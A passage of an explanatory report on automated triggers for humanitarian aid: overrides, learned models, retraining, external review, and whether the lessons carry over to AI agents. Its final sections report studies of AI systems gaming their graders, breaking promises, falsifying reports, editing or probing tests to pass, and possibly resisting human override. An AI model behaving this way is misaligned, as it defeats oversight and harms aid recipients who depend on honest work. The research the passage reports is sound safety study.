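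Discretion can also be unfair. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research finding that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black. And people don't necessarily intervene where they could do the most good. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

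The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed signs of a gain.

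The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for such oversight and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The requirement can then make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let its makers and buyers blame the person overseeing it. Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that its oversight plan works in practice. The public could then approve or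 reject the agency's case.

### From courtrooms to aid

Some of this evidence probably makes overrides look worse than they would be in aid. Developers can fit a bail algorithm to many thousands of cases, while a drought trigger may be based on 20 seasons of data, and the first Philippine typhoon model was based on 27 storms. A weaker model leaves more errors for people to catch, and those errors may also be easier to see. A judge has to guess what a defendant will do, but Malawi's working group could look at fields of ruined maize. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that human judgment should help in a case like that, where people have information the model lacks.

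The courtroom evidence may be too optimistic about overrides that withhold payment. Judges hear new cases every day and have at least some chance to learn from them. An aid official may face one such decision in several years, while under pressure to save money or avoid blame. Officials who stop a payment before a storm also can't yet inspect fields for damage, so they have to rely on another uncertain forecast.

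Green's demand for evidence is practical here because an override of an aid trigger is easier to evaluate than a bail decision. The agency's payment doesn't affect whether the drought or storm occurs. An agency would need to record each override, the reasons for it and the weather that followed. It should judge the decision by whether the hazard occurred, not by how much harm followed, since successful aid reduces the harm.

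Collecting enough cases is the main difficulty. Someone whose overrides were no better than a coin toss would get at least 8 out of 10 right about 5% of the time, so even ten cases provide only a rough test. A country that overrode its trigger once every three years would need 30 years to collect ten. But if each of the 262 frameworks active in 2025 had one override every 20 years, there would be about 13 a year in total. Their shared records could show within a few years how often overrides to pay or to withhold are right, though not which officials are good at making them.

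## What changes when the trigger is a model trained on data?

Most of the triggers covered so far use a rule that people wrote, so an official who wants to override a trigger can at least read its rule. When the trigger is a model trained on data, the part of the rule fitted to the data may be impossible to put into words.

Triggers based on trained models are still uncommon. Anticipation Hub's *Demystifying artificial intelligence for anticipatory action*, an account of a workshop for aid workers, gives communication and mapping as examples of how agencies now use AI. Other models inform analysts, who then make their own judgments. One, built by the Danish Refugee Council and IBM, estimates how many people will flee their homes. A few trained models feed a funding rule, and even fewer trigger payment without a further human decision. The clearest example is the UN's 2021 plan for Philippine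 typhoons, which made payment automatic once the predicted damage reached the threshold.

### Google's flood forecasts in Nigeria

Aid agencies in Nigeria use Google's Flood Hub, a forecasting service based on a neural network trained on river records. In June 2024 Google's charitable arm gave $4.6 million to the International Rescue Committee (IRC) and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, to help 7,500 people ahead of floods, according to the IRC (2024).

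GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) explains that staff chose six flood-prone wards in Kogi State, with 53 communities between them, and confirmed 4,600 people there as eligible. A consultancy used Google's river forecasts to map the land likely to flood. The trigger was met when the forecast showed 20% of a community's area under water. These triggers covered areas up to ten times smaller than the local government areas that most flood triggers cover.

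Every day, staff compared the forecasts with residents' reports of water levels, which helped them catch early floods that the AI alone might have missed. Between 29 August and 6 October, GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people. It paused payments in two wards to sort out identity problems, so another 1,400 people received their money on 24 October, three days after the flood peaked.

All 53 communities flooded, which is encouraging, but because none stayed dry, the pilot could not show how often the trigger would pay communities that did not flood. Google's forecasts reach only about a week ahead, so the early payments, made 15 to 53 days before the peak, must have followed earlier rises in the river. GiveDirectly reports that the share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%, but it gives no comparison group, and recipients also got a second transfer of $210.

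The IRC's earlier project in Adamawa State, in north-east Nigeria, used the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). GloFAS is a hydrological model, which simulates how rain runs into rivers, although The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024) calls it an AI model. Diaz and Royz, writing for Google in *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* (2025), say that the IRC then added Google's forecasts to the trigger that released cash to 3,000 households. The IRC is copying the approach in northern Kenya, where AI has provided dozens of forecast points in an area that had no flood forecasts.

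The UN's flood framework for Adamawa uses both GloFAS and Google's forecasts in its trigger, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). The framework released $7 million on 8 September 2025. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) attributes the activation to GloFAS, which forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. It is unclear whether Google's forecasts affected this decision. Nigerian agencies also confirmed the forecasts before the money was released, according to Anticipation Hub (2025), and the flood then came as predicted.

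Other triggers in the region do not use a learned model. The Nigerian Red Cross relied on GloFAS in September 2024 (Anticipation Hub, *The Nigerian Red Cross Society acts to protect people ahead of floods*, 2024). In January 2026, a UN trigger in neighbouring Niger released $5 million based on observed river levels (Larsen, *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise*, 2026).

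| Trigger | Source of the index | Learned? | Human step before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, Philippines, 2021 plan | Typhoon damage model | Yes | None once the threshold was reached |
| GiveDirectly, Kogi, 2024 | Google forecasts turned into flood maps | Yes | Daily checks with residents |
| UN, Adamawa, 2025 | GloFAS and Google | Partly | National agencies confirmed the forecasts |
| Red Cross, Adamawa, 2024 | GloFAS | No | The society decided to activate |

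### What became of the Famine Action Mechanism

In September 2018 the World Bank, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross announced a much more ambitious scheme, the Famine Action Mechanism. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were to help develop a set of AI models called Artemis (unrelated to the insurance publication) to forecast food crises. The alerts would "trigger pre-arranged funding and action plans", according to the World Bank (2018).

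The Monkey Cage's *The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (2018) objected that donors already had early warning systems, but food aid was chronically short of money. The delay in Somalia in 2011 supports this objection.

The World Bank's *Famine Action Mechanism (FAM)* page, from about 2020, describes more modest work. The partners had "explored" statistical models, work the Bank calls preliminary. They had also studied whether financial markets could cover the risk of food crises, contributed to a plan for Somalia, and helped design a new source of early funding within the Bank. The page lists 13 donors among the partners but none of the three technology companies, and it does not mention any money released by a model's alert.

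By 2020, the mechanism seems to have become a forum for research and coordination. *Addressing Food Insecurity Where It Matters Most* (2025), from the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, sets out plans to assess the Bank's work on food security from 2016 to 2025. That assessment may cover the mechanism's later history.

### Predicting food crises in 80 countries

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly data from 80 countries for 2007 to 2024 on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, displacement, food prices, past disasters and population. Its models predict whether an area will be in "crisis" or worse three, six or nine months later, as classified by either the IPC or FEWS NET, the US-funded warning network.

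The team trained each model on earlier months, tested it on the next four, then moved forward in time and repeated the process. This imitates real use, except that the team had filled some gaps in the economic data with later values, which may have helped the models slightly.

The main score combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct, across all possible thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and a model with no skill scores the same as the share of cases that are crises. In areas whose status changed over time, the best model scored 0.87 on IPC classifications and 0.84 on FEWS NET classifications. It also beat a simple forecast that repeated the last assessment.

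The score depends heavily on how common crises are. For Afghanistan, the model scored 0.963 on IPC data and 0.404 on FEWS NET data. Crises made up 90.7% of the Afghan cases in the IPC data and 29.3% in the FEWS NET data, so a model with no skill would have scored 0.907 and 0.293. The model therefore gained about 0.06 of the 0.09 available above that baseline on IPC data, and about 0.11 of 0.71 on FEWS NET data. In Nigeria it scored only 0.429, despite more than 11,000 test cases.

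The models did not perform well at predicting "emergency", the phase above "crisis", because in half the test periods fewer than 5% of cases reached it. This is a serious limit for a trigger, which has to identify unusual events. A model like this could help an agency compare countries where hunger is common, but it is less suited to triggering the release of money for a rare disaster.

The model also predicts an official classification, which is only a proxy for hunger. The *Nature Food* study found that IPC working groups probably undercount hungry people, so a model trained on their decisions is likely to undercount them too.

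### CERES

*CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes a simpler system that publishes weekly forecasts for 43 countries. The forecasts give the probability that each country will reach crisis, emergency or famine within 90 days, based on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, food prices, food consumption surveys and the latest IPC phase. Pedersen founded the company that runs CERES and sells subscriptions to it. All the outputs are advisory, and no funding trigger uses them directly.

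Pedersen set the initial weights in CERES by hand, drawing on published research and 87 past cases, so it is not yet a learned model in the full sense. Pedersen plans to replace them with weights estimated from the system's own results. CERES gave its highest alert to all four past crises Pedersen tested, including the 2011 Somali famine. But Pedersen had set the weights knowing about those crises, and the paper calls the test a "sanity check", not evidence that the system can predict new ones.

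CERES's record-keeping may be its most useful part. The system stores every forecast, with its date, in a public archive that nobody can edit, and later compares each one with the IPC's classification. Outsiders will be able to check whether countries given a 70% chance of crisis reach it about 70% of the time.

### More information, harder explanations

A learned model can use many more measurements than a rainfall trigger. The Philippine typhoon model, for example, includes building materials as well as wind. The same wind does more harm to weak houses, so including building materials should reduce basis risk where there are good data on past damage. In Honduras in 2026, a model that included food prices might have detected some of the hardship that the rainfall index couldn't measure.

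A trained model's predictions are harder to explain. Machefer and Ronco's team used TreeSHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs to show how much each one contributed. The level of food prices contributed most, but that does not mean high prices caused the crises. The team estimated causes separately by comparing unusually bad months in each place with other months there, adjusting for other factors.

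| Change in local conditions | Estimated rise in the chance of an IPC crisis three months later |
|---|---|
| High food price level | None detected |
| Sudden rise in food prices | 1.0 percentage points |
| Severe lack of rain | 1.9 points |
| Surge in conflict events | 1.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the conflict database |

Conflict events were among the least useful inputs for prediction but had the largest estimated effect. The effects are modest, and a fairly weak unmeasured factor could account for them. Still, an agency should not choose its response from a list of the model's most important inputs. If it did, it could spend money lowering prices and make the forecast look better without addressing the cause of the hunger, which would be a causal Goodhart effect.

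A learned model can also fail when conditions go beyond its training data. A decision tree, a common part of such models, sorts cases by tests such as whether the wind is above 200 km/h. If the strongest storm in the training data had winds of 220 km/h, the tree would predict the same damage at 280 km/h as at 220, all else equal, even though the wind pressure would be about 62% higher.

Hand-written models can make similar mistakes. Malawi's relied on an outdated assumption about the type of maize, but that was a single setting that researchers could find and change. In a learned model, the same assumption could be spread across thousands of fitted numbers, so developers usually retrain the model on newer data.

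### Freeze the model or retrain it?

Retraining a trigger model causes a problem because donors and governments have agreed to pay according to a particular model, and a retrained one may trigger payments in different circumstances. If they freeze the model to keep the payment conditions fixed, its predictions gradually become outdated.

Suppose a fund covers two districts, north and south, and pays when a model predicts that a district will lose at least 25% of its crop. The model predicts the loss by multiplying the rainfall shortfall by one number, which developers fit to past seasons. In three earlier seasons rain was 10%, 20% and 30% below normal, and farmers lost 11%, 21% and 29% of their crops. The best-fitting multiplier is 1.0, so the fund pays when rain is at least 25% below normal. Both districts sign the agreement.

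Northern farmers then switch to a drought-tolerant seed. In two more seasons, with rain 20% and 30% below normal, they lose only 10% and 15%. Nobody surveys the south in those years. When the developers retrain the model on all five seasons, the multiplier falls to 0.76. The new version looks better because the typical error over those seasons drops from 8.1 to 5.9 percentage points, but it pays only when rain is at least 33% below normal.

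The next season, rain is 30% below normal in both districts.

| | North | South | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crop loss | 15% | 30% | – |
| Frozen model predicts | 30% | 30% | Both |
| Retrained model predicts | 23% | 23% | Neither |
| Model retrained with seed type predicts | 15% | 30% | South only |

With the frozen model, the fund wastes money in the north, and with the retrained model it withholds money from the south, where nothing has changed since the district signed. The third version is correct for both areas, but only because someone found out which seed farmers were planting, which nobody did in time in Malawi. Even then, the north loses a payment it was promised, and its farmers may feel that the fund has penalised them for adapting.

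Successful aid can distort the training data too. Suppose that after the original three seasons, the fund makes its first payment during a drought with rain 30% below normal. The money buys irrigation, and farmers lose 20% of their crops instead of 30%. If the developers add that season to the training data without recording the aid, the multiplier falls to 0.87 and the fund will not pay again until rain is 29% below normal. Each success would make the next payment less likely. The developers could avoid this by adding past aid to the model as a predictor, but they would need good records of who received it.

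Even a small update to the weights can change a country's alert level if the country is close to the threshold. Pedersen gives the example of a country already in crisis, with a moderate overall stress score and no other warning signs. The published weights give it a 46% chance of emergency. Raising only the weight on the stress score by 10% would increase that to 51%, past the 50% needed for the highest alert. When Pedersen varied all the weights by up to 20%, 4 of the 43 countries changed alert level. Such changes do little harm while CERES is advisory, but if money depended on the alerts, a routine update could decide who received it.

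### When someone else updates the model

A model upgrade can also weaken a trigger that doesn't use machine learning. The operators of GloFAS upgraded it from version 2.1 to 3.1, with a major change to how it simulates rivers. In a University of Reading thesis, Hossain compared what the two versions would have forecast for the Brahmaputra River in Bangladesh between 1999 and 2018. Both were acceptable, but the older one predicted floods better. An agency whose trigger used GloFAS there could have been left with a worse index without changing its own agreement.

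An agency may not be able to freeze a forecast that another organisation runs, whether GloFAS or Google's, because the provider can switch off the old version. The agency could ask for notice of each update and for the new version's forecasts of past years, so it can reset the threshold before the next season. Machefer and colleagues cite a dispute in 2026 over whether Google's flood model was ready for use, and argue that such systems need continuous oversight and reproducible results.

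Retraining also requires people to keep measuring the outcome. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in* reports that cuts to US aid shut FEWS NET for a time. Machefer and colleagues' best models can work without a previous assessment, losing at most 7 percentage points on any measure of accuracy. But without new assessments, developers could not retrain such a model or tell whether it had become outdated.

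### How often to retrain

The right interval depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated and how much each update costs. Suppose an update costs *c*, including negotiations and the doubt it creates about future payments. Suppose also that the yearly harm from outdated predictions starts at zero and grows by *d* each year until the next update. If the agency retrains every *n* years, its average yearly cost is:

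*c*/*n* + *d*(*n* − 1)/2

The cost is lowest when the number of years between retrainings, *n*, is close to √(2*c*/*d*), where *c* is the cost of retraining and *d* is the yearly increase in harm. If retraining costs $400,000 and the harm grows by $50,000 a year, the agency should retrain every four years. If the harm grows by $200,000 a year, it should retrain every two. An agency won't know these amounts precisely, but the formula shows why retraining whenever new data arrive can be a mistake.

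People can also influence the result by choosing when to update the model. A fund that is short of money could retrain its model just before a likely payout and choose a version that does not trigger it. To prevent this, the parties could fix the retraining dates in the original agreement and ban changes during a season. They could also run the new version alongside the old one for a season before any money depends on it.

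### Version control and outside review

Software developers use version control, keeping a dated copy of every version and a record of what changed. For a learned trigger, the copy needs to include the training data, the fitted model and the threshold, so that an outsider can reproduce any past decision. Aid agencies already do something similar with their written agreements. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) for floods in Bangladesh is labelled "2025 Version". OCHA's *Nigeria* reports that participants in a review of the country's 2025 activation asked for an early revision of the framework and for triggers with several layers. They met in November, which left time to agree on changes before the next flood season.

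Version control shows what changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is an improvement. *The Centre's Predictive Analytics Focus* describes a system of outside review that OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data began developing in 2019. Reviewers first check whether a model is ready for review, then assess its technical quality, ethics and relevance to humanitarian work, and report the results.

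To review the Danish Refugee Council's displacement model, the Centre for Humanitarian Data brought in a team from the UN refugee agency that had built a similar model for Somalia. According to the centre's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council’s Foresight Model*, the team identified the model's strengths and weaknesses and the situations in which agencies should consider using it for early action. Such a review helps protect against relying on a model outside its training range, if the people who write the trigger respect the limits it identifies.

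The timing of a review also matters. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, stresses the need for models that experts have validated before a crisis or at its start. Yet the Centre published its report on the Philippine typhoon model in August 2022, 11 months after the UN endorsed the plan that used it and 8 months after Typhoon Rai.

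A review also applies only to the version the reviewers examined. Repeating it after every update would be slow and expensive, so the parties could agree in advance which changes require a new one. For example, they could run the old and new versions on the past 20 seasons and call in reviewers if the new version would have changed more than one payout.

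## Does the comparison hold for more capable AI systems?

A rainfall trigger compares measured rainfall with a threshold and cannot affect how much rain falls. An AI agent, which chooses its own actions over many steps to complete a task, could have a much larger role. An aid agency might give it a budget and the goal of reducing hunger in a region, then let it decide whom to help, where and how.

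| Point of comparison | Fixed trigger | AI agent | Does the aid record carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | Usually settles only when money moves | Could also choose people, places and goods | Weakens, because people made most of those choices |
| Range of actions | Pays or does not pay | Can send messages, place orders, commission surveys or edit files | Fails |
| Inspecting the rule | Anyone can read a written threshold | Nobody can read the rule directly, and its stated reasons may be incomplete | Weakens |
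| Adaptation | Changes when people revise it | Can respond differently after every new piece of information | Weakens |
| Response to being judged | Only the people around it respond | The system itself may act to please whoever scores it | Fails for the system, transfers for the people |
| Speed | A few readings a season | Could make thousands of decisions a day | Transfers, because people still have to settle exceptions in advance |

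### Choosing who gets help

Aid agencies have much more experience letting rules determine when to pay than whom to help. Researchers have tested language models on choosing whom to help, but mostly with invented hospital patients. The project closest to humanitarian aid, *AllotNet* (2026), is a planned model of people's moral judgments about who should receive aid, and its developer has no data from real participants yet.

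*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models on real records from homelessness services in St. Louis. The models read households' answers to official questionnaires and judged, pair by pair, which household was more vulnerable. The researchers turned these judgments into a full ranking, then repeated the process. Correlations between the first and second rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so a family near the top of one list could be far down the next.

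The models' rankings also had almost no relation to the official vulnerability scores. That doesn't prove the models wrong, since the official scores were poor at predicting which families and young people caseworkers chose to help. The disagreement between runs is a clearer fault, although some of it may have arisen because each run compared a different random 40% of pairs. The researchers also had to use small models that could run on their own computers, because the records were confidential.

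A larger model gave more consistent answers, but it strongly favoured some descriptions of patients over others. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) describes a test on 8 October 2025 in which researchers asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to choose between two patients 30,618 times. The instructions stated that both patients had the same medical need, prognosis and expected benefit. When the researchers repeated identical questions, the model gave its most common answer 92.9% of the time. The table shows how much a single change in a patient's description moved that patient's chance of selection from 50%.

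| Change in the description | Change in the chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Indigenous instead of White | +30.7 points |
| Black instead of White | +16.3 points |
| Aged 90 instead of 60 | −8.9 points |
| Major donor instead of non-donor | −18.0 points |
| Friend of the institution's leaders instead of no connection | −19.4 points |
| High-status job instead of hourly or service work | −19.5 points |

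The model favoured poorer and less well-connected patients, the reverse of what hospitals have often done. Some people would defend part of this pattern as help for disadvantaged groups, but nobody had told the model to follow such a policy, and an agency that adopted it would have to defend it in public. The model also chose the patient listed first in the question 76.6% of the time, which no theory of fairness supports.

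The experiment probably overstates what would happen in practice. The model had to pick one of two equal patients, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome, whereas a hospital could draw lots. But giving a model that option may not be enough. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues found that language models were much less willing than people to express indecision about who should receive a kidney, and rarely did so even when they could choose to flip a coin. Further training on a small number of examples often brought the models closer to human answers.

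Newer or larger models do not necessarily agree more with people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about whether their share of some goods was acceptable. The models matched individual human answers between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest rate, while the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61%. The models generally judged allocations more strictly than people did, including when the story was about refugees or disaster supplies. People also disagreed among themselves, so no model could have matched everyone. The study left out fairness based on need, which is a more serious gap for aid.

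Bias seems to be common, though its direction and size vary. *KillBench* (2026), by the company White Circle, reports biases in all 15 models tested on forced life-or-death choices. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared ten models on children's emergency cases and found that neither greater size nor medical training guaranteed less bias. A small model that the researchers trained further for the task was the least sensitive to irrelevant details in most analyses. An agency would therefore have to test the specific model it planned to use.

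### New information and irrelevant information

Malawi's drought index did not account for the fact that farmers had switched to a different type of maize. A language model could take such a change into account, but irrelevant facts may also influence its output.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) asked four models how strongly they would recommend each of two patients for treatment. Both patients would gain about 20 years of healthy life if treatment worked. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B had 82.5%, so the expected gains were 17 years and 16.5 years. The study instructed the models to focus on clinical considerations. It then added one sentence about the patients' social circumstances and asked again.

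The models shifted towards Person B when told that Person B was the main carer for a family or came from a lower-income background. The effect shrank as the medical difference grew, and disappeared when the gap was 5 years. Irrelevant case numbers had no significant effect, so the models were responding to the meaning of the added sentence and not just to being asked twice.

The size of the shift also differed significantly in 16 of 32 comparisons depending on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. Three of the models usually moved further towards Person B when their first answer was visible, while the fourth tended to stick to its first answer. An agency could therefore get different decisions from the same facts depending on whether it updated an existing case or opened a new one. A rainfall trigger doesn't have this problem, because its result depends only on the rainfall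 figures and the written rule.

Wording also affected the choice. GPT-5-mini switched to Person B in nearly every run when the researchers used loaded terms, such as "disadvantaged" for Person B's background and "privileged" for Person A's. In Colombia, officials and families had to falsify answers to get a lower poverty score. With a language model, a local official might be able to move a district up the list just by writing a more emotional report, and an auditor who checked the facts would find nothing false.

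### Can anyone inspect the rule?

A language model has no written threshold that an outsider can check, but it can explain its choice in plain words and answer follow-up questions. If the explanation gives the actual reasons for the choice, this could be an improvement for a family who would otherwise receive only a score.

The comparison may not hold for more capable systems, because a model can act on beliefs it never mentions in its written reasoning, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was taking account of how its work would be scored, even where neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned scoring.

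An agency can still learn a lot about a model by changing one fact at a time and seeing how the decision changes, as Gandhi and Balas did. A model is easier to test this way than a human official, who couldn't decide 30,000 invented cases in a day. But the tests cover only the facts that somebody thinks of changing, and the agency has to repeat them whenever the provider updates the model.

### Acting to raise the score

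The largest difference between a trigger and an AI agent is that the agent can influence the index it is judged by. A drought trigger with a poor index will pay in the wrong years, but it can't make the index less accurate. Suppose an aid agency scores an agent on the share of people who report hunger in a monthly phone survey. The agent could improve its score by sending food. It could also send most of the food to villages with good phone coverage, or schedule the survey just after a distribution, either of which would make the survey a worse measure of hunger.

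*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose goal includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The machine keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its score on that goal.

This example uses invented numbers but follows the form of one in the paper. An aid agency cares equally about meals delivered, speed, local farmers' income and the community's trust. No feature can fall below zero, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of one feature eventually requires giving up more of the others than the last unit did. The agent's goal includes only meals and speed.

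| Stage | Meals | Speed | Farmers' income | Trust | Agent's score | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent helps, because the agency had been neglecting meals and speed. Then it goes too far, perhaps by importing so much free food that farmers cannot sell their crops. Its score rises at every stage, so a manager who looked only at the score would have no reason to stop it at the best point.

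Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at a final state, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If any trust remained, the agent could give up a little of it to deliver a few more meals, so it would not have finished. A second theorem shows that the result can be arbitrarily bad for people if, roughly, a missing feature can fall far enough and limited resources prevent gains elsewhere from making up for the loss.

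This is why a better optimiser can make a faulty proxy more harmful. A weak agent might never get past the middle row of the table, while a stronger one with the same goal would reach the bottom row. But the theorems assume that the agent keeps optimising and that nobody changes its goal. Triggers mostly avoid the problem because they release a limited sum and then stop.

The paper also supports two remedies, which are limiting how much the machine changes the world and letting people update its goal as they see the results. Aid agencies already revise their triggers, but the Philippine Red Cross took almost two years to revise its typhoon threshold, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

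### A system that responds to its grader

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what different parties wanted. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If each copy does what it learned the grader prefers, the researchers call the model reward-seeking. They used training documents instead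 of stating the grader's wishes in the question because a capable model may recognise such a question as a test.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They started with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often chose the grader's preferred option over the one preferred by users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the shift is unlikely to come only from later versions learning better from the documents.

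The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
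| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. This is weak evidence that it would stay honest under a different grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

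The method also gave sensible results on models whose training was already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. On a simple choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

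The main evidence comes from one training run, short programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so it doesn't show how often a finished product would behave this way. The increase was also smaller and less certain on some coding tests. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in newer models. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's early submissions concealed code that could reveal how the hidden tests worked.

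An AI aid agent that behaves well only under evaluation might do careful work in districts that auditors usually visit and cut corners elsewhere. Some people in aid programmes have behaved like this, such as the Colombian officials who learned the scoring formula. Agencies can copy the defences that work against people, including surprise checks and measures that are hard to fake. But those defences rely on the scoring rule itself being passive. A rainfall index is no more accurate when evaluators are watching, so using one gives agencies no experience with a system that may behave well only under evaluation.

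### Would the system accept an override?

An official who decides to override a rainfall trigger may have to persuade donors, but the trigger cannot resist. An AI agent with access to email, payments and its own software might be able to act before anyone could stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it.

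In their game, a machine is unsure whether an action would be good for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.

If the person always judges correctly, they allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. They allow the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so the average value of waiting is:

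6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is greater than 2 whenever *e* is below 0.4. The machine should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time, because the person's decision carries information the machine lacks. As the machine becomes more confident, it has less to learn from the person.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
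|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

In this example, the machine defers only if the person's chance of error is lower than the machine's estimate of its own. That is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified. But suppose it estimates a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%, and the person errs 20% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 8 and waiting 7, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 4, so its overconfidence halves the value obtained.

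Designers cannot solve this by maximizing the machine's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with too much uncertainty becomes less useful because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing. The loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from, as a general aid agent would.

Real systems may also violate the assumptions behind the result. The most important is that the machine is trying to do what is good for the person. A reward-seeking system would instead decide based on whether the override would lower its score, so the calculation above would not apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

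The person may not know enough to judge the proposal, especially if the agent writes the summary they rely on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version of the game without full information. In the original paper's model, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but a tired official could approve a disastrous plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

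The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. In the Philippines, a decision that came after the typhoon would have been useless, so a machine whose only goal was to help the people in the storm's path could have a good reason not to wait for approval. An agency would need to decide before the storm which actions the machine may take without asking.

### Faster than its reviewers

Typhoon Rai left no time to negotiate an exception to the trigger, and AI agents could leave people too little time to review decisions even outside emergencies. If an agent made 1,000 allocation decisions a day and a person needed five minutes to check each, the agency would need more than ten full-time reviewers.

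Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated disaster patients competing for hospital beds and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to make the decisions. The patients came in pairs with identical medical needs who differed in nationality, religion, body type or a similar detail. Paired patients got different outcomes 6.9% of the time when one model did everything and 6.1% when nine agents divided the work, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the different outcomes within pairs may come from chance variation in the model's answers rather than bias.

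Separate reviewers made more difference to whether anyone noticed problems. A model that checked its own decisions objected to fewer than 1% of them, while separate reviewing agents objected to between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule they were checking. The reviewers missed 18.4% of the unequal outcomes when they had enough time and 43.8% when they could review only one case per turn. Under that limit, they judged the cases they saw about as well, but saw only 65.6% of all cases.

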